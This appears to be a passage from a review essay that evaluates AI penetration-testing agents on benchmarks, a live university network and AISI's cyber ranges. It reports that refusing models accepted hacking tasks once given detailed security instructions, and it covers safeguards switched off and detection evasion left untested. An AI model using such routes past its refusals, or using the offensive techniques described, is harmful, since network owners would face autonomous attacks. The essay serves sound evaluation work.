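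With the same model, TermiAgent's score fell from 45% to 24% when hints were removed, but it scored 56% on TermiBench. TermiBench is meant to be more realistic than the capture-the-flag challenges, yet it was easier for this agent, so more realistic targets are not necessarily harder. An agent designed for one kind of target may also do badly on another. TermiAgent solved none of AutoPenBench's four cryptography challenges with any model, whereas the benchmark's own simple agent solved all four with GPT-5.

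### TermiAgent's memory and its stock of exploits

TermiAgent is meant to solve two problems: agents lose track of useful information as the record of an attack grows, and public exploit code often doesn't run.

For the first problem, TermiAgent stores its findings as a tree that branches by service and then by possible attack. When the agent is working on a database, for example, the harness gives it only the findings on that branch, without the failed attempts against the mail server. The agent's planner receives a short summary, and the part that writes commands receives more detail.

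Exploit code can have missing dependencies or incompatible versions, like the old software that CVE-Genie tried to rebuild. A language model reads each public project and records what the code needs and how to use it. Ordinary software then packages the exploit in a container with a short manual. The researchers prepared 1,378 exploits this way and added 1,077 from Metasploit, a widely used collection. They checked one packaged exploit for each of the benchmark's 30 flaws, and 19 worked. None worked when the researchers left the list of required code libraries out of the packaging process.

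With Qwen3-30B, removing the packaged exploits reduced the number of servers taken over from 118 to 83. Giving the model the whole memory tree instead of the relevant branch reduced it from 118 to 39. That was still far more than the five VulnBot took over with the same model, so the two features don't explain the entire difference between the agents.

Selective memory seems to have helped TermiAgent at every noise level, but the results don't show that it helped most on crowded servers. Without it, TermiAgent lost about 55% of its 36 successes on servers with seven harmless services, compared with roughly 70% of its successes on the other servers. The creators conclude that selective memory is critical on crowded servers because this group had the largest number of losses, nearly 20, but TermiAgent had also succeeded most often there.

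The choice of model mattered surprisingly little. A version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters gained control of 137 servers, more than GPT-5 or any other model in the study. GPT-5 refused in only 11 of 1,150 attempts, so safety refusals don't explain its lower score. As with Incalmo, much of the performance seems to come from the software around the model.

That software was also well matched to the test. The creators built their stock of exploits from flaws published between 2015 and 2025 that let an attacker run commands remotely, the same kind they put in TermiBench. They found 231 public projects with exploits for the benchmark's 30 flaws. An attacker could build a similar stock, so this is a reasonable measure of the danger from known flaws. But the comparison puts agents without such a stock at a large disadvantage, and TermiAgent would probably score lower on flaws with no published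 exploit.

### The missing baseline

The study didn't compare TermiAgent with a strong, simple agent on the TermiBench servers. AutoPenBench's own agent was an obvious candidate, since with GPT-5 it solved twice as many challenges as TermiAgent, but the study left it out because the agent's design is closely tied to AutoPenBench.

They suspect that GPT-5 had seen AutoPenBench's published solutions, which use that agent. This is possible, but they give the end of GPT-5's training data as 30 September 2024, and Gioacchini and colleagues' paper dates from October, so the solutions would have had to be online before the paper. A strong model may also do better in a simple harness than in one that splits up its work.

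Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, tested several agents on 120 vulnerable machines, with identifying names removed and no hints. Without human help, PentestGPT again made little progress after the initial scan. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a far stronger baseline than the older systems and often obtained an interactive shell, although it was not designed for hacking. It noticed when a command had stalled, stopped it and tried something else.

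Success required both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code. When Wang and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in another harness, or o4-mini in Claude Code, the agent did not pinpoint the exploitable flaw on any machine. The results show that an agent could succeed without hints by late 2025, when TermiBench's older systems were a poor guide to what agents could do. Each target had only one service, however, so the results don't show how Claude Code would handle irrelevant services.

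### Nineteen models on 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested newer models on a set of servers much like TermiBench's. The team, which includes some of TermiBench's creators, reused 27 of the 30 flaws and all 14 harmless services. But it kept the agent the same and changed the model, whereas the earlier study was mainly a comparison of agents:

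| | TermiBench evaluation | 300-server test |
|---|---|---|
| Servers tested | 230 | 300 |
| Harmless services per server | 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 1 or 3 |
| Selection | Random within each noise level | Five servers per flaw at each noise level |
| Exploits supplied | Metasploit and packaged public code (TermiAgent) | Metasploit |
| Attempts per server | 5 | 3 |
| Newest model | August 2025 | December 2025 |

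The number of attempts can change a score considerably. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 100 runs of each of four models on the same server. One small Qwen model succeeded at a database attack in 44% of its runs. If each run has an independent 44% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 82% in three attempts and 94% in five. TermiBench's scoring was therefore more generous to unreliable agents.

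Luo and colleagues told the models only the two machines' addresses and the goal of obtaining a shell. Their harness summarizes older parts of the attack but gives no advice about hacking methods. These are some of the results:

| Model | One harmless service | Three harmless services |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 17.3% |
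| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.0% | 10.7% |

With ordinary tools and three attempts, Gemini 3 Pro beat TermiAgent's best overall result of 60%, which used packaged exploits and five attempts. TermiAgent's additions still seem valuable for weaker models. At the same two noise levels, it gained control of 40% and 42% of servers with Qwen3-30B, compared with 29.3% and 17.3% for the similar Qwen3-32B in the plain harness. The difference in attempts accounts for some of that gap.

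Average success across the 19 models fell from 38.9% to 36.2% when the number of harmless services rose from one to three. Luo and colleagues describe this drop of only 2.7 percentage points as a 7.3% difference, which is a relative figure. The result is more reliable than TermiBench's because every flaw appeared equally often at both levels. Qwen3-32B dropped the most, by 12 points, so irrelevant services can still be a serious problem for some models.

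### When one harmless service hides the vulnerable one

Every server in the 300-server test had at least one harmless service, so the test can't show the effect of adding the first one. Judging from the logs, adding the first could matter more than adding the next two. In one run, the agent used a scanner's default settings, which skipped the port of the vulnerable service. The scan did find a harmless remote-login service, and the agent assumed the search was complete and attacked that service. When a default scan found nothing, agents often went on to scan every port and found the flaw.

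Luo and colleagues classify this as improper tool use, which accounted for 42% of failures. Another 46% came from inadequate tools, such as a Metasploit collection with no exploit for the flaw. In some of the remaining failures, the agent had identified every service but kept attacking harmless ones.

One agent also failed because its search was too specific. It correctly identified the version of Elasticsearch, a search program, and included the version number when it searched Metasploit for an exploit. The search found nothing because Metasploit listed the exploit under the program's name alone. In other runs, the agent chose the wrong exploit for the right service and kept adjusting that exploit's settings instead of trying another.

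From this breakdown, Luo and colleagues conclude that tools and their misuse limit the leading models more than reasoning does. This is only partly convincing, because although a missing exploit is a tooling gap, deciding whether a scan is complete or when to abandon an exploit requires judgement. Every model had the same tools, but success correlated strongly with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability (0.89 and 0.83 at the two noise levels), so better models evidently used the tools better.

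Gemini 3 Pro also took over a server through a flaw published in April 2025, three months after the model's training data ended. It identified the program, searched Metasploit for the program's name and ran the exploit it found. Although the flaw was new to the model, the procedure was familiar, and someone else had already written the exploit, which was the difficult part.

The test setup was still simplified in other ways. The harmless services were current versions that ran independently of the vulnerable one, nobody defended the network, and every server was known to be vulnerable.

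## ARTEMIS: an agent on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports an authorized test in which ten professional penetration testers and several hacking agents, including the team's own agent ARTEMIS, looked for weaknesses in the live network of a university's computer science department. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a working network, whereas the builder of a test server knows which flaw it has. An agent on a working network may also have to search thousands of machines for one worth attacking.

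### About 8,000 machines and no planted flaws

The network belonged to Stanford University, according to an account published by Gray Swan, a security company that took part in the study (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*). It had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, or sections, five of which were accessible only through a private connection. Most of the machines ran Unix-like systems, but the network also had a few Windows machines, internet-connected devices and small computers built into other equipment. The researchers did not add or remove any machines. The university checked for known vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on installing updates.

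Each professional received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and a Kali Linux machine. The researchers asked them for at least ten hours of work and gave them access for four days. The agents used the same kind of machine. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted, and the other agents ran until they stopped on their own.

Because real people depended on the network, the rules banned destructive actions. A researcher watched every session and could end it by stopping the agent, shutting down its machine or disconnecting it. The university's IT staff also watched the network for problems.

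There was no flag to find, so Lin and colleagues gave points for each valid finding:

- If the participant exploited the flaw: severity + difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation.
- If the participant only confirmed the flaw: severity + difficulty of detection − 0.2 × difficulty of exploitation.

Severity was worth 1 to 8 points and each kind of difficulty 1 to 10. For example, a critical flaw (8 points) with a difficulty of 3 on both scales earned 14 points if the participant exploited it and 10.4 if not.

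### One model in several harnesses

In ARTEMIS, a supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and starts sub-agents to investigate targets. In this test, it ran up to eight sub-agents at a time. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. If the supervisor marks the work as finished too early, the harness summarizes what has happened, clears the context window and starts a new session.

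The team tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and a mixture of five models as supervisors.

| Harness | Model | Running time | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Sonnet 4, mixed supervisors | 10 hours counted | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 10 hours counted | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 17 minutes | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
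| CyAgent | Sonnet 4 | Under 2 hours | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | Under 2 hours | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | Stalled early | 0 | 0 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | Refused | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | Refused | 0 | 0 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

On the university network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as much with the ARTEMIS harness as with CyAgent, the agent from the Cybench study. But it solved about the same share of Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges with each, 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. Testing only on small, separate puzzles would therefore not have revealed most of ARTEMIS's advantage on a large network.

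Every harness that produced findings could already run commands, and ARTEMIS mainly added a way to organize long work, so its lead is weak evidence of a tooling gap even though the model stayed the same. Some of the lead may be due to running longer. Codex reached 73% of the GPT-5 version's score in less than 3% of the time, and ARTEMIS's sub-agents are modified copies of Codex. Restarting Codex repeatedly for ten hours would have been a useful baseline.

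The effect of the model is less clear. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to Sonnet 4's better knowledge of security, but the versions also had different supervisors. In CyAgent, where only the model changed, Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by just four points. Dhakal and colleagues criticize penetration-testing papers for changing the harness and the model together.

Incalmo had done well on its designers' simulated networks, but on the university network it stalled while exploring and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid sequence of tasks. The comparison is inexact because the model and the goal also differed.

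MAPTA and Claude Code got zeros because the models refused the task, so these results are not evidence of brittleness. The same models accepted the task in ARTEMIS. Jones reports that detailed security instructions were enough to get them to accept it, without any trick to get around their safety training.

### A Windows desktop on a web page

TinyPilot is a device that shows a computer's screen on a web page and lets the visitor control its keyboard and mouse. Some of the university's TinyPilot devices required no password, so anyone who could open the page could take control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found this flaw. Its detection difficulty was rated 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score, which is for flaws that are part of a product's normal, documented functions.

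ARTEMIS missed the open desktop during the scored test. The agent could download a web page as text but could not operate a browser's graphical interface. It searched online for known flaws in TinyPilot, reported some less serious configuration mistakes and moved on. Under the scoring formula, the GPT-5 version's TinyPilot report earned 3.8 points, while exploiting the open desktop would have earned 10.

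The researchers then tested whether the GPT-5 version could find this flaw and three others with hints. They gave it five levels of help, from detailed hints down to just the name of the machine, and up to two hours at each level. The agent found each flaw at least once, but succeeded in only 8 of the 20 trials. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognizing flaws than exploiting them.

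The paper reports the TinyPilot results inconsistently. According to the text, the agent found the open desktop with medium and high levels of hints, but the table shows success with medium hints and with only the machine's name. If the table is right, the agent could find the flaw without a graphical interface or a description of what to look for, and its main mistake in the scored test was moving on too soon. Each hint level had only one trial, so luck could also explain the table's odd pattern.

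Working in text caused false reports too. ARTEMIS tried default passwords on a website, received the standard code for a successful page request and reported that it had logged in. The login had failed, and the site had sent it back to the login page. Someone using a browser would have seen the login form again, but the agent could have avoided the mistake without a graphical interface by checking the text of the page it received.

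### An old server that browsers refused to open

The opposite happened with iDRAC, a controller that Dell builds into servers so that administrators can manage them remotely. Six of the professionals found a controller that had a modern web page and still accepted its factory password. An older controller had the same flaw, but none of the professionals got into it. It used outdated encryption, and modern browsers refused to load its page.

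Both versions of ARTEMIS used curl, a common command-line program for fetching web pages, and told it to skip a security check on the connection. Because curl returns a page as text, the agents could read the response and continue as usual.

The professionals also had curl on their Kali machines. They probably gave up because they were used to working in a browser and took its error message as final. An agent that did the same would count as brittle for not trying another installed program when the first one failed.

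Brittleness therefore depends on how well an interface suits the environment. An agent that works in text is at a disadvantage when the important information is in a picture, as is a person who relies on a browser when it won't open the page. In these two cases, using the command line gained the GPT-5 version 14 points for the factory password and lost it 10 for the open Windows desktop. Agents and people might have ranked differently on a network with more graphical consoles and fewer old servers.

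People also lost track of promising leads. One of the strongest professionals made a note to investigate a directory server, which stores information about a network's users, but never returned to it. ARTEMIS started a sub-agent for such leads as soon as they appeared. One of its logs contains the same outdated ldapsearch option that GPT-4o had used in Cochise, but the agent still exploited a directory server.

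### Does giving the agent a screen help?

Peng and colleagues describe graphical interfaces as a special kind of interactive tool and point out that agents can't reach many web flaws by sending requests alone. If agents failed only because they lacked a tool, an agent with a screen and mouse should do well.

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 web-security challenges from older capture-the-flag collections, including Cybench. The models controlled a Kali Linux desktop by clicking and typing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving four challenges (11.1%). GPT-5 solved three, and Sonnet 4 solved none.

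To make the screen easier to understand, Ren and colleagues also tried adding a text description of the buttons and other elements, and putting numbers on parts of the image. Neither made a significant difference. The agents could usually read the screen, but they often noticed a clue and didn't use it, or switched tools after a minor error instead of finding the cause.

Skill with ordinary software did not reliably carry over to hacking either. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27.1%, the reverse of their order in HackWorld. This looks like a limit on generalization, though the two models differed by only four challenges in HackWorld. The study didn't compare the desktop with a plain shell, so it is unclear whether the screen helped or hindered the agents.

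These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at operating a desktop. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026), a paper on automating laboratory instruments, reported in March that the best systems were approaching or exceeding human performance on some tests of software use. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% on OSWorld by September. The model scored 75.7% on Dong's own benchmark, which checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and clicking errors were still among the causes of failure.

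Agents' performance on longer tasks is harder to judge. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take an average of more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most require several applications or services. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) put the best completion rate at 20.6% in July. In late August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for an agent called Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results may not be comparable, because the July figure counts only fully completed tasks and the August figures may give partial credit.

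Steelman Labs, a company that favours a different approach to computer use, also argues that agents mostly work around the graphical interface instead of clicking. This is sensible when a text-based alternative exists. It would be less useful on TinyPilot, where the Windows desktop is shown as video and the agent has to look at it to know what to click.

Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In the genuine failures, poor planning and failure to check results were more common than mistakes in carrying out actions, such as clicking errors. This matches what Ren and colleagues found in hacking tasks with older models.

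The TinyPilot failure was probably due largely to missing tools, since a person only had to open the page and look. A 2026 model with a browser would have a good chance of noticing an open Windows desktop. But most of the recent evidence for this skill comes from ordinary office and web tasks, and the HackWorld results suggest that it may not transfer to hacking. A direct test would be to rerun ARTEMIS on the same targets with the same model and a browser. The agent should also keep its command line, since a browser alone would have failed on the old Dell controller.

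### One network and ten hours

The live test was more realistic than a benchmark, but it covered only one network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the test had too few participants for reliable statistical comparisons. The strongest professional had also studied the network from outside before receiving a machine, which gave that person a head start.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. More time might have helped the professionals return to leads they had dropped. It might also have helped ARTEMIS, which, according to Jones, was still finding flaws after eight and a half hours.

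The defences were weaker than they would be in a real attack, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. An agent that scans thousands of machines and runs several investigations at once may be easy to detect, so its score could fall sharply if defenders were trying to stop it.

Lin and colleagues, who created ARTEMIS, also ran the comparison. They mention in an appendix that they designed a second version of the harness after comparing the agent's behaviour with that of one of the professionals. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS may have benefited from lessons learned on the same network, an advantage Codex and CyAgent lacked.

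## The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, up to Zero Energy

The builders of a cyber range can restore every machine to its original state between runs, so they can test the same agent a dozen times, which isn't possible on a live university network. AISI has reported results from three ranges of its own. Before April 2026, no model had finished either of the first two. On 1 December, AISI reported that two models had solved the third and hardest range in every completed run.

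### From puzzles to whole networks

AISI's early automated tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving on from them. A typical challenge is at best a handful of Linux containers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. It rarely has any monitoring to avoid. Attacking a company network also involves a lot of tedious exploration, which challenge designers leave out because it would bore human players. Ghanem thought this exploration was probably one of the bottlenecks most worth measuring in AI agents.

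Existing ranges did not quite suit AISI's needs either. Many taught or tested a single weakness and did little to confuse the player about what to do next. Software that assembles ranges from standard components does not easily produce clues that connect distant parts of a network, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another section. AISI therefore designed its own ranges and ran them as virtual machines (simulated computers) on large physical servers. Using virtual machines let it include Windows, firewalls and unpatched software.

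By May 2026, AISI's puzzles had also become too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, announced seven months later, solved all six of the longest tasks every time, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours.

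### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, according to The Decoder. The agent starts without any logins and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

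Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI planted a weak route in each range for the agent to find, and both ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
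| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the April test of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Three of its ten runs completed every step, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

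Small improvements in reliability can have a large effect on an attack this long. If every step has the same chance of success and the agent gets only one try at each, it needs to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and about 98% to finish 60%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have been only slightly less prone to getting stuck than the first. Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are harder than others, so the true figures will differ. With only ten runs of each version, luck could also explain much of the gap.

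In the first Mythos Preview result on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the sections with ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. On any long range, an agent that stops early never reaches the unfamiliar equipment further on, so its final score can't show how it would have handled that equipment.

The agents could use up to 100 million tokens per run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how five models' progress on The Last Ones depended on that budget. Three models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens, so a smaller budget would have made them look less capable than they were. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress earlier, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview also levelled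 off, but after completing many steps.

This helps to separate slow agents from stuck ones. An agent that loses time to frozen programs or bad commands can still succeed with a larger budget if it eventually finds a way round them. Extra tokens did little for Sonnet 4.5, so wasted effort wasn't its only problem. But the levelling-off doesn't show whether a better tool would have helped.

### A hardened network with no planted route

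Ghanem wanted ranges in which an attacker must explore without knowing whether a route leads anywhere. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower only partly met that aim, because a working route was certain to exist. Zero Energy does not guarantee one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and exploit their own route through a network whose design has passed a security review.

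The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Active Directory systems, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. The network is hardened, unlike GOAD, which is deliberately vulnerable. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run automated endpoint protection, software that tries to detect and block attacks on each computer.

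The agent began on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no login for it. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the scrambled password of the built-in administrator account. AISI gave it no other guidance. The agent had no internet access, so it could not download missing programs or look up unfamiliar error messages.

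| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

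Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network. A model with a true success rate of 75% would have only about a 3% chance of a streak that long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed for its older, easier ranges.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less informative. OpenAI released the model in July, so only about four months separate complete failure from consistent success. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The tests of token budgets on The Last Ones suggest that this is realistic.

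### Models that build and repair their tools

The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them and combining what they learned on different systems. Zorz reports that they also built or repaired their own tools and drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI was particularly struck by this kind of behaviour, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

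An agent that works this way can get past many of the small obstacles that stopped older ones. In Happe and Cito's tests, for example, badly formatted lists of machines produced false network errors. An agent that runs experiments can try the same command on a single machine, see that it works and conclude that the list caused the errors.

Repairing a tool goes further, because the agent no longer depends on a person to notice the fault. In most of the earlier experiments, researchers supplied the fix, such as EnIGMA's debugger interface or Incalmo's five actions, so it worked only for problems they had foreseen. A model that can write a replacement tool during an attack can also handle unexpected problems, although this takes time and tokens.

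This complicates the distinction between a tooling gap and a generalization limit. If a weak model fails because it lacks a tool, that failure is a tooling gap, but a stronger model may close the gap by writing the tool itself. Better general ability can therefore remove tooling failures without any change to the harness, so the number of failures that look like tooling gaps depends on the model.

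The models probably did not succeed by recalling a published solution. Zero Energy was new, so no walkthrough could have been in their training data, as GOAD's may have been. The models certainly relied on general knowledge of Windows and its protocols, as a human expert would, but applying that knowledge to a network with no known solution is much closer to generalization than repeating a published attack is.

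The models also could not have passed by attacking an imitation of the target, because an imitation would not have contained the administrator's password hash. Attacking an imitation was a common fault in He, Wu and colleagues' firmware tests.

It is less clear how new the behaviour is. The earlier ranges had planted weaknesses, and an agent that can get in with a known technique has little reason to do original research. Mythos Preview might have run similar experiments on a network that required them. The comparison between Sol and the Astra models is more useful because all three faced the same range, but it only compares results, so Sol may have tried the same approach and run out of budget.

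"Repairing a tool" also covers jobs of very different difficulty. Fixing an error in a script it has just written is routine for a coding agent, and even GPT-4o could fix some of its own commands in Cochise. Noticing that a standard tool gives wrong results on one unusual system is much harder, because the output may not look like an error. Counting the repairs in the logs by type of fault would show how far the new models had moved beyond routine fixes.

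### The mistake in the router

Because of a configuration error in the range, its router let the agent disguise connections from the Kali machine as connections from inside the network. The agent could then directly reach protected internal services and the servers that manage logins. The intended design required it to take over one of the outward-facing machines first.

The agents still lacked a login, but the error gave them much the same access as an intruder who has already broken into a first machine. AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise". The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

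The error matters less for comparisons with the older ranges, because The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also assume initial access. In that respect, Zero Energy ended up more like them than AISI had planned. The hardened services, the missing route and the lack of guidance still made it a different kind of test.

Faults in a test environment usually lower scores, as broken capture-the-flag challenges do, but Zero Energy's fault helped the agents. A pass-or-fail score would not have revealed either kind of fault. When a benchmark has a planted attack route, its builders can compare the agent's path with that route and investigate any difference. Zero Energy had no intended route, so someone had to study what the agents did and decide whether the network should have allowed it.

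The mistake also made the range a more realistic test of brittleness. An agent that depends on a predictable environment should do badly when a router doesn't behave as designed. Here the unplanned behaviour created an opening, and the agents had no hint that it existed. Finding it may have been easy, since testing what a router lets through is a standard part of an attack. But a fixed system like Incalmo can't exploit such an accident unless its designers included an action for it.

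Accidents like this are common on real networks, where many attacks begin with an incorrect setting. Zero Energy had specialist designers, a formal review and five months of work, and it still went into use with a serious error. Most companies have less help and older equipment. A network can be much less hardened in operation than in its design, and attackers face it as it operates.

The error also limits what the 23 successful runs can show. They were all on one network with the same set of mistakes, so they are strong evidence that the models could solve that network reliably, but they are not 23 separate tests of hardened networks. If the router were corrected, the models might take longer or fail on some runs.

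### What Zero Energy still left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Switching them off makes the results more useful for measuring brittleness, because it avoids zero scores caused by refusals, as occurred in the ARTEMIS study, which give no information about brittleness.

The network had automatic endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems responded to its alerts. An agent could therefore fail repeatedly without anyone cutting its connection or changing a password. On an actively defended network, the same trial and error might get it caught in the first hour. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

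AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows defence that includes a feature protecting stored login secrets. The defence worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, which is how AISI ran Windows in its ranges. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move through a company network, so turning it off may have made some steps easier. The machines were also missing security updates released from September onwards.

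The network's small size could have helped or hindered the agents. It had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. Zorz adds that it lacked the legacy systems that build up in most organizations. This omission matters most for brittleness, because agents are most likely to encounter outdated encryption, unfamiliar output and incompatible tool versions when they work with old software. The live network in the ARTEMIS study had some legacy systems, such as the old Dell controller.

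Zero Energy therefore has stronger defences than the earlier ranges, but is tidier than a working network in most other ways. The models showed that they could deal with defended services, but had fewer chances to show how they would deal with services that were just old or unusual.

The NCSC said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026). But the agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards.

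AISI also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the agent might all improve it.

### Real products and interrupted attacks

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its FrontierCyber tests use current software and hardware instead of a purpose-built network. As in Zero Energy, the agent gets an objective, and nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

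| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and below the elite level they match the models' results poorly. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol did worst of all on the easy ones. Sol evidently failed for reasons other than those Irregular's testers considered when they sorted the challenges. Practical obstacles, such as getting an unfamiliar product to run or respond, might be part of the explanation because they can be as bad on an easy target as on a hard one, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

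One of Irregular's examples resembles the behaviour that AISI later saw. On an up-to-date mobile device, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw that let an app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them. The model reverse-engineered the relevant system components, tested its idea on databases it controlled, and confirmed that the exploit worked before using it on the target message. This was a separate evaluation on a very different system, so AISI's observation is unlikely to be peculiar to one Windows network.

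GPT-6 Astra also found a flaw in a widely used database and wrote an exploit for it. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest. The model found another flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

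Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but "hardened" means different things in the two tests. A single well-protected product may have no flaw that the model can find. A network combines many products and settings, and the attacker needs only one workable route through them. Zero Energy also had the router error and a missing Windows defence. The model's median run there took nearly 43 hours, and a difference in the time or tokens available could explain some of the difference in results.

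Irregular's other main test deals more directly with recovery. *CyScenarioBench* describes private, multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents, with misconfigured machines, legacy systems, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and simulated employees who react to attempts to deceive them. The agent has to choose between branches of an attack and recover when the network is not in the state it expected, for instance after one of its own actions has gone wrong. These scenarios include some of the untidiness that Zero Energy lacked.

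GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If all ten count equally, it succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine. It could therefore finish most of the scenarios, but not reliably. On Zero Energy it succeeded in every attempt, and the untidier environment in these scenarios may be one reason for the difference.

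The 59% score covers whole scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the model recovered from a particular failure. An agent can also succeed by avoiding mistakes. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

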